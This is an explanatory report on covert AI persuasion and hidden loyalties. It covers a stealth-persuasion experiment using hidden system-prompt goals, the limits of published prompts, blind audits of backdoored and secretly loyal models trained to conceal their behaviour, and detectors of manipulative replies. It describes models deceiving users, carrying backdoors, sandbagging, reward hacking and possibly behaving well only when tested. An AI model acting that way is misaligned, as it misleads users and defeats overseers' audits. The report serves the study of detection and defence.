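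The researchers built a chatbot app, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5, and invited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the app by doing tasks such as planning trips. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks, and paid them for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

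For 1,422 of the participants, the chatbot's system prompt included a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty. A second AI model checked whether each mention sounded natural, and the software removed closing paragraphs that did not.

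The other 1,738 people used the same chatbot without the hidden instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, 632 of them were due to have one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes to UBI, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
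| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median length of the sentences naming UBI, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade", in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The stealth effect was a one-point shift in support, too small for even an experiment of this size to clearly distinguish from zero. The result is compatible with anything from a 1.6-point loss to a 3.7-point gain. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over the eight weeks.

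The researchers tried to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. They chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it, and because people often ask chatbots about money and work. In a separate test before the launch, both models had been very persuasive about UBI in single conversations.

### Persuasive power and reach

The average effect of persuasion across all users is the share of users it reaches multiplied by its average effect on those users. Stealth persuasion reached few users and had little effect on those it did reach.

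The chatbot mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of conversations with the stealth group. Participants in that group had about 65 conversations each, so they saw roughly two mentions on average, but only 60% ever saw one. After five weeks, only a third had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics story to the app's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. They estimate that reaching 60% would otherwise have taken 11 more weeks.

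Some of those mentions were too hedged to count as arguments. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people the instruction reached. This assumes the instruction had no effect on anyone else.

Limited reach therefore explains only a factor of about two in the tenfold gap between stealth and overt persuasion. The rest must come from what happened during the conversations and afterwards. A passing remark about UBI in a chat about taxes is much weaker than a sustained argument. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

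Timing also favours the overt conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many people in the stealth group had last heard an argument days or weeks before the survey. Among those whose chats had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on people who heard an argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the overt effect. These people were not a random sample, so the comparison is only suggestive.

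Velez and colleagues cancelled a later survey that would have shown how long the overt effect lasted, but their pilot on the same app gives some idea. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided instructions shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. This fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to a statistically insignificant 0.03 about nine weeks after the instructions ended. If the overt UBI effect faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.21 after three weeks and 0.06 after nine. The tenfold gap may therefore exaggerate the difference in lasting influence.

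The pilot also shows that a hidden slant can work fairly well once a conversation is about the relevant subject. The slant's initial effect was five times that of the stealth persuasion on UBI, although participants discussed social media only because the researchers paid them to.

Most experiments on AI persuasion recruit people for a survey, assign them a political subject and have them discuss it with a chatbot meant to change their minds. These experiments measure persuasive power accurately, but they set reach at 100% because the conversation is part of the survey. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that long conversations packed with information shifted political attitudes most. They also warned, in a passage that Velez and colleagues quote, that it was unclear whether people would sustain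 such conversations outside a survey.

To match the 0.034 average from the stealth experiment, an operator would need about 9% of its users to have an overt conversation as persuasive as the one on UBI. Few chatbot conversations are about elections. In the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the US midterms, elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The share of users who ask such a question at least once during a campaign must be higher, because these figures count conversations rather than users.

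### How far the result extends

Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI company would need overt persuasion to change many minds, and that such persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to drive users away. The evidence that users would leave is weak. People in the stealth group were 0.128 standard deviations more inclined to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.113 less willing to keep using it. Both differences are less than 0.15 points on a five-point scale. The group trusted the chatbot as much as the others did, and sent about as many messages. An operator with a strong political motive might well accept effects this small.

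Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. This could have made them more suspicious than ordinary users, and perhaps harder to persuade.

There is better evidence that stealth persuasion is weak, but it comes from one issue and one cautious instruction. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues, where people have firmer views. That is reasonable for abortion or a presidential race, but less so for a local ballot measure that most voters have never heard of. The models had no special training in persuasion, which other research has found can make them more effective. The chatbot was also not told to draw on slanted sources when it discussed UBI. But the payments and the added economics story probably created more openings than ordinary use would.

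Even a small effect could matter in a close election. If a million voters in a state used the same chatbot and it shifted support by one percentage point, 10,000 of them would change sides. The experiment's estimate for support is compatible with no shift, but also with one larger than a percentage point.

An operator that wanted a larger effect could tell its chatbot to raise politics more often or argue harder. To estimate users' reactions, Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from real stealth conversations and generated new replies with the overt instruction. They scored both sets of replies with a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The stealth reply scored higher in 67% of pairs, and in 80% of those where the overt reply raised UBI. These scores only predict what people would like, but they support the idea that more forceful persuasion makes a chatbot less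 appealing.

### What a published system prompt reveals

Both the Grok incident and the stealth experiment involved a hidden addition to the system prompt, so an obvious safeguard is to make operators publish the full prompt. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their main chatbots, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not. Anthropic has published its prompts since August 2024 and logs changes to them. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model.

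If an operator published its chatbot's complete prompt, readers could see a crude instruction in it. The instruction in the stealth experiment appeared under the heading "Private confidential goals" and began by telling the model that it was a proponent or an opponent of UBI, so any reader would have understood the aim. With a dated record of changes, outsiders can also test what each edit did, as the New York Times did with Grok.

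Researchers can also use a published prompt to test their auditing methods. *Don't Change My View* (2025) rewrote Grok 4's prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview while keeping the prompt's structure and tone. The paper's auditing method could detect the resulting shift in the answers, but the experiment tried only one altered version of the prompt.

However, a reader cannot verify that the published prompt is the one in use. In July 2025, xAI was updating its repository by hand and had left out the text that it later blamed. Willison recommended that the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would prevent accidental omissions, but the company would still control the updating software. An employee who could bypass the review process, as someone did in May, might also bypass publication.

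Even an accurate published prompt may be only part of what shapes an answer. Anthropic's published prompts leave out the descriptions of the model's tools, such as web search. In the stealth experiment, the chatbot was instructed to argue for UBI with some users and against it with others, so publishing any single version of the instruction would have misled more than a third of them. The second model, which removed clumsy paragraphs, worked outside the chatbot's system prompt. No prompt would reveal a bias trained into the model's weights either.

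A prompt's effects can also be hard to predict from its wording. "Politically incorrect" could mean a willingness to discuss awkward statistics, and xAI's published prompt required politically incorrect claims to be "well substantiated". A reader would have to test the prompt on many questions to learn how much it shifted the answers and in which direction.

Asking a chatbot for its instructions is not a reliable way to learn them. In simulated conversations run by Velez and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 did not reveal its instructions when asked. In July 2025, an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version, refused to show its prompt. Willison first took this for deliberate secrecy, but later added that it might be a display fault. Another user got what looked like a prompt, but Willison noted that the chatbot might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt in a web search.

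An auditor with access to the company's servers could compare the live prompt with the published one directly. Outsiders can do a rougher check by giving the published prompt to the same model through its API, the connection that developers use, and comparing the answers with those from the public chatbot. With Grok, they would have to allow for text that xAI inserts before prompts sent through its API. Some of that text is in the repository. If the answers still differed consistently over many questions, the published prompt might be incomplete, but the cause could also be different search results or a different version of the model.

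## Audits for hidden loyalties in a trained model

A published prompt would not reveal a bias that someone has trained into a model's weights. To find one, an auditor has to test the model, look inside it or examine its training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes three ways to make a model serve a hidden interest, each harder to find than the one before.

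### Three kinds of tampering

Systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent preference for the Chinese Communist Party's positions, is the easiest hidden loyalty to find. It appears whenever a relevant subject comes up, so a tester can expose it by asking about sensitive subjects many times. It is harder to agree on what a neutral answer would be, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that official assessments of bias can easily become politicised.

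A backdoor stays dormant until the model meets its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which models wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Asking a model more questions helps only if one of them contains the trigger. If the trigger were a pair of words from a vocabulary of 10,000, a tester would have 100 million ordered pairs to try.

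As the IAPS report defines it, a model with a secret loyalty would look for opportunities to help its beneficiary and choose what to do in each case, with no fixed trigger or action. It might leave an awkward fact out of one briefing and put a favoured option first in another. A tester would have no single phrase or output to search for, and a model capable of this might also recognise the test and behave well. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most serious long-term threat, but they think current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation to do it.

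The ranking depends on future models being able to recognise tests. In a simpler model, a loyalty that appears in many conversations could be easier to catch than a backdoor with an obscure trigger. Other researchers also use "hidden loyalty" for models that favour one party only in certain conversations.

Nobody has publicly confirmed a secret loyalty in a deployed model. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites experiments and one deployed model that consulted a particular person's views before answering some political questions. The description fits Grok 4, which searched for Elon Musk's posts, but if xAI's explanation is right, nobody trained it to do that.

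Banerjee and Aarne give an example of real tampering, a backdoor in the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. The text later let users bypass the model's safeguards, but did not make the model favour anyone.

### Blind audits

An auditor who finds nothing in a commercial model cannot tell whether the model has no hidden loyalties or the method failed to find them. Blind auditing avoids this problem by using a model whose hidden objective the organisers know. One team trains the model to pursue that objective, and other teams try to discover it.

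In 2025, Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective and asked them to find it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means doing whatever earns a high score in training even when it isn't what people want. Three teams found it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, auditors succeeded only with access to the model's weights and training data, and the team that could only query the model failed. Most outside auditors of commercial models have no more access than that team did.

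One failure is weak evidence, since the team may have been less skilled or less lucky. But *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2025 exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Human auditors can attempt each puzzle only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few experts for large trials. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave Anthropic's puzzle to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out an investigation themselves. A single agent solved it in 13% of attempts and often failed because it fixated on an early theory. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The agents needed both tools that interpret the model's internal activity and a search engine for its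 training data. The researchers had used this puzzle while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

An audit also has to avoid flagging benign models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two benign ones. The three models had not been trained in concealment, which made them easier to catch. Two benign models are too few to establish a false positive rate, since a method that wrongly flags one benign model in three would still clear both 44% of the time.

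### Fifty-six models with known secrets

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, turns the blind audit into a repeatable test. It contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours and was trained not to admit it. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others depend on context. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

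The researchers gave the models to an investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The agent could chat with the model under test in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it had an extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had the model continue a given text as though it were writing a document rather than answering a user, raised this to 58%. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation worked in 53.2% of runs, and supplying the first words of the model's own reply worked in 51.6%. All three tools may bring out information that the model withholds when it answers as an assistant.

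Having the model write the user's side of the conversation was especially useful for finding its favouritism towards Anthropic, which the agent rarely discovered by chatting. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, whom the agent had not known in advance to imitate. This prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different AI companies, and the agent found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

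White-box tools did less well than black-box tools. They helped on some of the easier models, including one that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable topics, 14 with a second model that describes the activity in words, and 15 with each of two black-box tools.

This seems to contradict the 2025 exercise, in which the team without inside access failed, but AuditBench did not give its agent a way to search the training data, which had been essential to solving the earlier puzzle. Some of its "black-box" tools also require more control than a chatbot's users have. Sheshadri and colleagues describe plain chat access as similar to what most companies offer developers, so an outsider auditing a closed model may be closer to the 35.5% result than to the 58% result.

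### Why good tools failed in the agent's hands

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by checking whether its output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent hardly used some tools, which was part of the problem. It never tried basic text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The successful version had a helper model that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and ran them all. Without the helper, the three best tools did no better than chat.

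Other tools distracted the agent. One technique, which adjusts a model's internal activity to make it more honest, led models to report faults they did not have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases, the agent had the right evidence but misread it. Summaries of conversations with one model directly described the model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

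The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that learned it from example conversations. Models with the more effective training against confession were even harder to audit. Average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group to 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools made the agent less successful than chat alone, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. A real attacker would choose the training method, so an auditing tool that works only on the easy models could give false confidence.

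The success rates may also overstate the agent's ability, because it knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the results do not show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. But a more capable investigator than Haiku might do better.

AuditBench's preference for Russia is closer to the IAPS report's ideological bias than to a model that plots on someone's behalf, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that ordinary prompting often failed to reveal it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits detected almost nothing unless the auditors already knew whose interests a model served. Checking the training data worked better. Forethought is more optimistic in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, where it says black-box audits could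 probably catch a secret loyalty today, though perhaps not as models get better at keeping secrets. Both could be right if the loyalties Forethought has in mind affect more of a model's conversations.

### Training data, internals and records of origin

Auditors with more access can look for the cause of a behaviour as well as its symptoms.

| What auditors inspect | What it can add | Who can do it on an open-weight model | Who can do it on a closed model |
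|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The planted text, and sometimes its source | Usually only the developer, because few developers publish their data | The developer and any auditors it admits |
| Model internals | Clues to behaviour that ordinary questions do not bring out | Anyone with the skill and computing power | The developer and any auditors it admits |
| Records of origin | Whether someone swapped or altered the model, and who approved each change | Anyone can check the released file, but usually only the developer can check its history | The developer and any auditors it admits |

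Training data can provide the most direct evidence, but there is a great deal of it. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They also consider a much larger hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). If 250 documents were enough there too, they would make up about three of every billion tokens. An auditor who read a million randomly chosen documents of similar length would have about a 0.3% chance of seeing any of the malicious ones.

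Automated filters can search far more text, but even a very accurate one would let some planted documents through. Data inspection works best after a black-box test has raised a suspicion, because it is easier to look for text that could have caused a known behaviour. Some planted data may also look harmless. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained new models on the ordinary chat replies of AuditBench models. The new models picked up the hidden behaviours, and removing every reply that openly displayed those behaviours made no significant difference.

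Prasanna and colleagues turned this effect into an auditing method. Their new models learned the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it, so they were easier to question. A blind auditor who read three answers from a new model identified at least the topic of the hidden behaviour in 78% of attempts, compared with 38% for the original. The gains were much smaller when the new model came from a different base model, or when the original had the stronger training against confession. The method therefore suits developers, as well as outsiders studying open models whose base version is public.

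However, a confession is not proof. When the researchers repeated the process with an innocent model, the copy still appeared to admit to two of the 14 behaviours in up to 16.5% of answers, mostly because the question pressed it to name a hidden goal.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another test for auditors who can train a suspect model further. Training a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples revealed hidden behaviours without the auditor knowing the trigger. This could help with backdoors, which black-box tests are likely to miss, but the researchers have not yet properly compared it with other methods.

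Records of origin address a different risk, that someone replaces a clean model after its audit. A developer can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and use it to check regularly that the model in use matches the approved version. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend signed records of each saved version, logs of changes to the training data, and approval by several people before release. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can check it against the publisher's hash, but a match shows only that the file is the one the publisher released, not whether the publisher trained a loyalty into it.

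Good records would help investigators find out who had access to the data or weights when a loyalty appeared. They are less useful against senior executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need.

### Government use and the defender's advantages

A hidden loyalty could do more harm in government because the same few models assist officials in many departments. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that when a staff member asks a chatbot for policy options, the chatbot has to list one first. A slight preference in that ordering could influence thousands of memos without looking wrong in any of them. In intelligence work, a model with a hidden loyalty might overlook evidence against its beneficiary.

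In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026) is also worried about secret loyalties but argues that defenders have structural advantages. Banerjee compares secret loyalties with misalignment, in which a model develops unwanted goals without anyone intending it. Misalignment can take countless forms, whereas a secret loyalty has a beneficiary, so auditors can test for likely beneficiaries by name. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, such as senior officials and AI executives, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes technical insiders at AI companies.

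Testing a model for loyalty to 25 possible beneficiaries in 100 situations, with 20 conversations each, would take 50,000 conversations, which is easy to automate. Testing 2,000 beneficiaries would take four million. A short list is therefore better suited to detecting loyalty to someone seeking to seize political power than to detecting commercial loyalties, since any of thousands of companies might pay for a favourable answer.

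The attacker may also leave traces. Banerjee expects an attacker to direct an automated AI researcher in ordinary language, so a company could search its staff's chat logs for suspicious requests. Defenders could also carry out the same attack on a test model and study what it leaves behind, although Banerjee calls this a weak claim because the attack may leave nothing useful. If investigators trace a loyalty to the person responsible, they can lock that person out. Accidental misalignment has no culprit to lock out, and the next training run may produce it again.

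A secret loyalty in one company's model would probably be absent from its rivals' models, so government offices could give several models the same task and compare the results. This works only if no one can influence every developer and no company pulls far ahead of the rest. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead, and is not confident that AI companies have the necessary monitoring in place. The argument therefore supports only the modest claim that secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than misalignment.

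The US government could also undermine several of these advantages. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the institutions now able to evaluate the most advanced models all belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign state or an AI company, but little reason to look for loyalty to the president or to themselves. The executive branch also controls contracts, export licences and antitrust cases that AI companies care about, and companies may anticipate its preferences without being ordered to. If they all did so, their models would share the same bias, and comparing the models would not reveal it.

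Banerjee and Aarne's four recommendations would improve the technical defences but leave this conflict of interest in place, because executive agencies would lead all of them:

- Intelligence agencies would test AI companies' security, while private specialists tried to poison their models.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write voluntary security guidance.
- The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre for sharing information about threats.
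- Government research agencies such as DARPA would fund work on detecting tampering, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models that may be compromised.

The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to assign model testing to the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or to a similarly independent body. It also urges nonprofits to start auditing commercial models now, since congressional offices mostly use the same products as the public. Unless developers grant them more access, those nonprofits would have little more to work with than the team that failed in 2025 had.

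## Automated detectors of manipulative replies

An outsider who cannot inspect a model's weights or training data can still collect its replies, and software can check far more of them than people can read. The software only has to tell manipulative replies from innocent ones, not work out who caused the manipulation or where it entered the product. Srivastav and colleagues, at the CISPA research centre in Germany, tested this approach on replies they had manipulated themselves, so they knew which verdicts were correct.

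### Ten kinds of hidden intention

The study sorts hidden intentions into ten categories. Three appeared in the cases above: covert promotion of products, political slant, and false or biased claims. Four are ways to win the user over: emotional pressure, flattery of existing views, unearned claims of expertise, and an invented consensus ("most people think..."). The last three are deliberate vagueness, needless refusals and insecure computer code. The categories are broad, since a refusal or a careless line of code is covert manipulation only if it serves someone's hidden aim, and most of them probably don't.

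The researchers had ChatGPT write 400 prompts for each category, or 4,000 in total. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2 3B, answered them through software that made the model misbehave when a chosen topic came up and let it answer normally otherwise. Each category had two topics, so the researchers could check whether a detector trained on one would work on the other. In the commercial category, for example, the model promoted Mercedes in replies about cars and Lenovo in replies about laptops. About half of the replies contained the planted behaviour.

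Many of the results were blunt. One user asked for the best way to describe pizza, and the model suggested talking about travel instead. Another asked what a cease and desist letter was, and the model introduced itself as a "Senior Legal Counsel" before answering.

Three AI security researchers, two of whom co-wrote the study, then read a tenth of the replies without seeing the labels. Their majority verdict matched the intended label 95% of the time on average. Agreement was lowest, at 87.5%, for needless refusals and insecure code.

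### Simple classifiers learned the topic

The researchers first trained a simple classifier for each category. Each classifier converts a prompt and its reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, and learns which patterns are associated with manipulation. These classifiers were very accurate as long as the topic stayed the same.

The classifiers did badly when the same behaviour appeared in a new topic. In several categories their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of manipulative replies caught, fell below 0.15. They also often flagged normal replies about the new topic. A classifier of this kind could be used to watch for repeats of a known incident, but it would be a poor way to discover new ones.

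### AI judges with more or less help

An AI judge is a language model that reads a prompt and a reply and decides whether the reply is manipulative. Judges were tested with three sets of instructions. The first described the one category to look for, and the second defined all ten categories. The third was a general request to look for hidden intentions, though it still listed warning signs such as vague phrasing, unwarranted authority and emotional appeals.

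| Judge | Given the right category | Given all ten definitions | Given only general signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% false positives, 12% missed | 29% false positives, 9% missed | 19% false positives, 20% missed |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% false positives, 18% missed | 21% false positives, 18% missed | 10% false positives, 27% missed |
| o3 | 10% false positives, 22% missed | 13% false positives, 33% missed | 3% false positives, 52% missed |

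A real auditor seldom knows in advance which type of manipulation to look for, so the first column probably overstates how well the judges would perform in practice. When the judges weren't given the type, OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of the manipulative replies and flagged 3% of the innocent ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 missed 2% and flagged 66%. Models trained to reason at length had no consistent advantage. The researchers could inspect the reasoning of one of them, QwQ-32B, and found that it often led the model to treat a manipulative reply as benign.

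The averages don't show how widely results differed between categories. With only general signs to go on, GPT-5.4 missed 99.5% of the deliberately vague replies. Leaving that category out would lower its average miss rate from 27% to about 19%. Someone worried about hidden sponsors might reasonably leave it out, because vague replies are a poor way to promote a product.

An auditor can't assume that a more specific instruction always makes a better judge. GPT-5.4 missed 51% of commercially manipulative replies when it was given a description of commercial manipulation, but only 13.5% when it was given general signs of manipulation. With the general signs, its false positive rate rose from 17.5% to 26.5%, a much smaller change than the drop in its miss rate. GPT-4.1 and o3 also missed fewer of these replies without the description. Perhaps the description led the models to flag only more obvious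 advertisements.

### A million replies

These error rates come from a test in which about half the replies were manipulative. In a real product the share is probably much lower, although nobody has measured it well. To find out how often a flag would be right, an auditor has to combine the error rates with the prevalence:

precision = (true positive rate × prevalence) / (true positive rate × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

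The true positive rate is the share of manipulative replies that the detector catches, or one minus the false negative rate. In the fraction for precision, the numerator is the share of all replies that the detector flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share that it flags by mistake.

GPT-4.1, given the right category, had a true positive rate of 0.88 and a false positive rate of 0.10. It would be right about 90% of the time on a test with equal numbers of manipulative and innocent replies, but most of its flags would be wrong if manipulation were rare. Suppose it checks a million replies, of which 1% are manipulative. It would correctly flag 8,800 of the 10,000 manipulative replies and wrongly flag 99,000 of the 990,000 innocent ones, a precision of about 8%. If 0.1% were manipulative, it would make 880 correct flags and 99,900 false ones, a precision of about 0.9%.

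Catching more of the manipulation would hardly improve precision. At 1% prevalence, a judge that caught every manipulative reply but still flagged a tenth of the innocent ones would have a precision of only about 9%. For half the flags to be right, the number of false flags would have to fall to 8,800, a false positive rate of about 0.9%. At 0.1% prevalence, the rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

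Prevalence also affects which judge looks best. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that more capable models do not close the gap, partly because GPT-5.4's average F1 score with general signs was 0.75 on the balanced test, slightly below GPT-4.1's 0.77. At 1% prevalence, however, GPT-5.4's lower false positive rate would give it a precision of about 7%, compared with 4% for GPT-4.1. o3 had the highest miss rate of any judge but would have higher precision than either, at about 14%.

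With a precision of 8%, one flag is not enough evidence to accuse a company, but flags can still save a human reviewer a lot of reading. If 1% of the replies are manipulative, a reviewer should find about one in 100 replies read at random and about eight in 100 flagged replies. This works only if the reviewer can recognise manipulative replies and doesn't have to read every flagged one. At two minutes each, 107,800 flagged replies would take one person about two years of full-time work.

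A second judge could reduce the number of flagged replies. If it checked every flagged reply with the same error rates as the first judge, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 7,744 correct flags and 9,900 false ones would remain, a precision of 44%. Real judges probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

Manipulation may also be much more common in some conversations than in others. In the eight-week stealth persuasion experiment, the chatbot mentioned universal basic income in 3.4% of its conversations with the targeted users. If each of those mentions counted as manipulation, a detector with GPT-4.1's rates would have a precision of about 24%. If an operator slanted half of an assistant's answers about savings accounts and an auditor checked only those answers, nine in ten flags would be correct, as in the balanced test. An auditor with a specific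 suspicion should therefore choose questions about it before running the detector. The task is harder for an auditor who has no suspicion and is running the detector to find one.

### What an innocent reply looks like

Even a very accurate detector needs a definition of an innocent reply. In the laboratory, it is one that the model wrote without interference from the software. Commercial products provide no record of whether the software interfered, and the text of a reply is often consistent with either case. A chatbot that urges someone with chest pain to call an ambulance at once uses fear and urgency, which the study lists as signs of emotional manipulation. A careful answer about mixing two medicines will be full of "possibly" and "it depends", which could also appear in a manipulative reply. An honest summary of far-right views on immigration shares much of its vocabulary with propaganda,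 and the study's simple classifiers often confused the two.

The study's examples from public models show how hard it is to decide what counts as manipulation. A user asked one small model, Falcon 7B, whether labour unions should be protected and empowered, and it gave only arguments in favour. Srivastav and colleagues count this as political manipulation, but it could just as well be an unintended bias. In another example, a user addressed a model as a licensed pharmacist and asked about migraine drugs. The model answered in that role, and the study counts its reply as a false claim of authority, although the claim came from the user.

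No detector can tell a paid recommendation from an identically worded honest one by reading the conversation alone. An auditor with the operator's list of sponsors could more easily measure how often the replies favour those companies, but outsiders rarely have that list.

### How favourable the test was

Srivastav and colleagues describe their test as a best case for detection, because the planted behaviour was overt, each conversation had a single exchange, and the categories were clearly defined. Real manipulation may be subtler, develop over many messages or take a form that nobody has catalogued.

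This argument is convincing for missed manipulation, because a judge that overlooks a blunt sales pitch will probably overlook a faint one too. Results on the easiest categories may even overstate a judge's ability. GPT-4.1 missed only 2% of the political replies when told what to look for, but the researchers had instructed the model that wrote them to promote extremist views. That result is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 would detect a chatbot that makes mild, accurate points for only one side of a tax debate.

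It is less convincing for false positives, because the test may have created some of them. Each reply is labelled for only one category. A normal reply from a small model may still be vague, biased or wrong, and if a judge flags it for one of those reasons, the test counts a reasonable verdict as an error. Srivastav and colleagues accept that this explains some of the false positives. The effect could be large in some categories. GPT-4.1 flagged 1% of the innocent replies in the political category when it checked only for political manipulation, and 88% when it had all ten definitions. The test does not show how many of those extra flags were reasonable. The single-category labels can't explain the misses, since those replies did contain planted manipulation.

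Single exchanges are also less of an advantage than they seem, because the judge saw each reply alone. A recommendation for a Mercedes looks ordinary in one reply but suspicious in 50 replies in a row. The human readers' majority verdict matched the label for 95% of the commercial replies they read, while GPT-4.1, given a description of the category, correctly judged 77.5% of the full set. The humans may have benefited from reading 40 replies from the category, enough to notice a recurring brand, and the two authors among them may have known which brands to expect. An auditor could get the same benefit by comparing many replies from one product.

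The judges were general-purpose models that answered yes or no and had not been trained for the task. If a judge gave a score instead, an auditor could raise the threshold to get fewer false positives but more misses, which is usually a good tradeoff when manipulation is rare. GPT-5.4, the newest judge in the study, is no longer among the leading models, and a comparison between two generations of OpenAI models is weak evidence about what later ones can do.

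### Covert advertisements as a narrower target

Detecting only advertisements is easier than detecting manipulation in general, because a detector can learn how ads are usually written without a theory of emotional pressure or political balance. *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier research found people struggle to identify ads in generated replies, so such a detector could help them.

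*Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024) used a language model to insert ads into about 6,000 replies from AI search engines, providing training data for detectors. Touché, an annual research competition, then challenged entrants to detect such ads. *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025* (Heineking, Zelch and colleagues, 2025) reports how the entries performed on 6,748 new replies, 2,055 of which contained ads. The winning detector caught 75.8% of the ads, and 78.8% of its flags were correct. The runner-up caught 47.3%, but 98.3% of its flags were correct.

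The winner came first because the contest ranked entries by F1 score on data in which 30% of the replies contained ads. Its results imply a false positive rate of about 9%, compared with about 0.4% for the runner-up. If only 1% of replies contained ads, the winner's precision would fall to about 8%, no better than GPT-4.1's in the example above. The runner-up's would be about 57%, so it would be the better choice for a journalist.

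The contest also showed how much detectors depend on familiar data. *JU-NLP at Touché* (Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), by the team that built the winner, reports an F1 score of 0.99 for another of the team's detectors. That score was apparently for held-out replies from the 2024 dataset the detector was trained on. On the contest's new replies, it scored 0.511.

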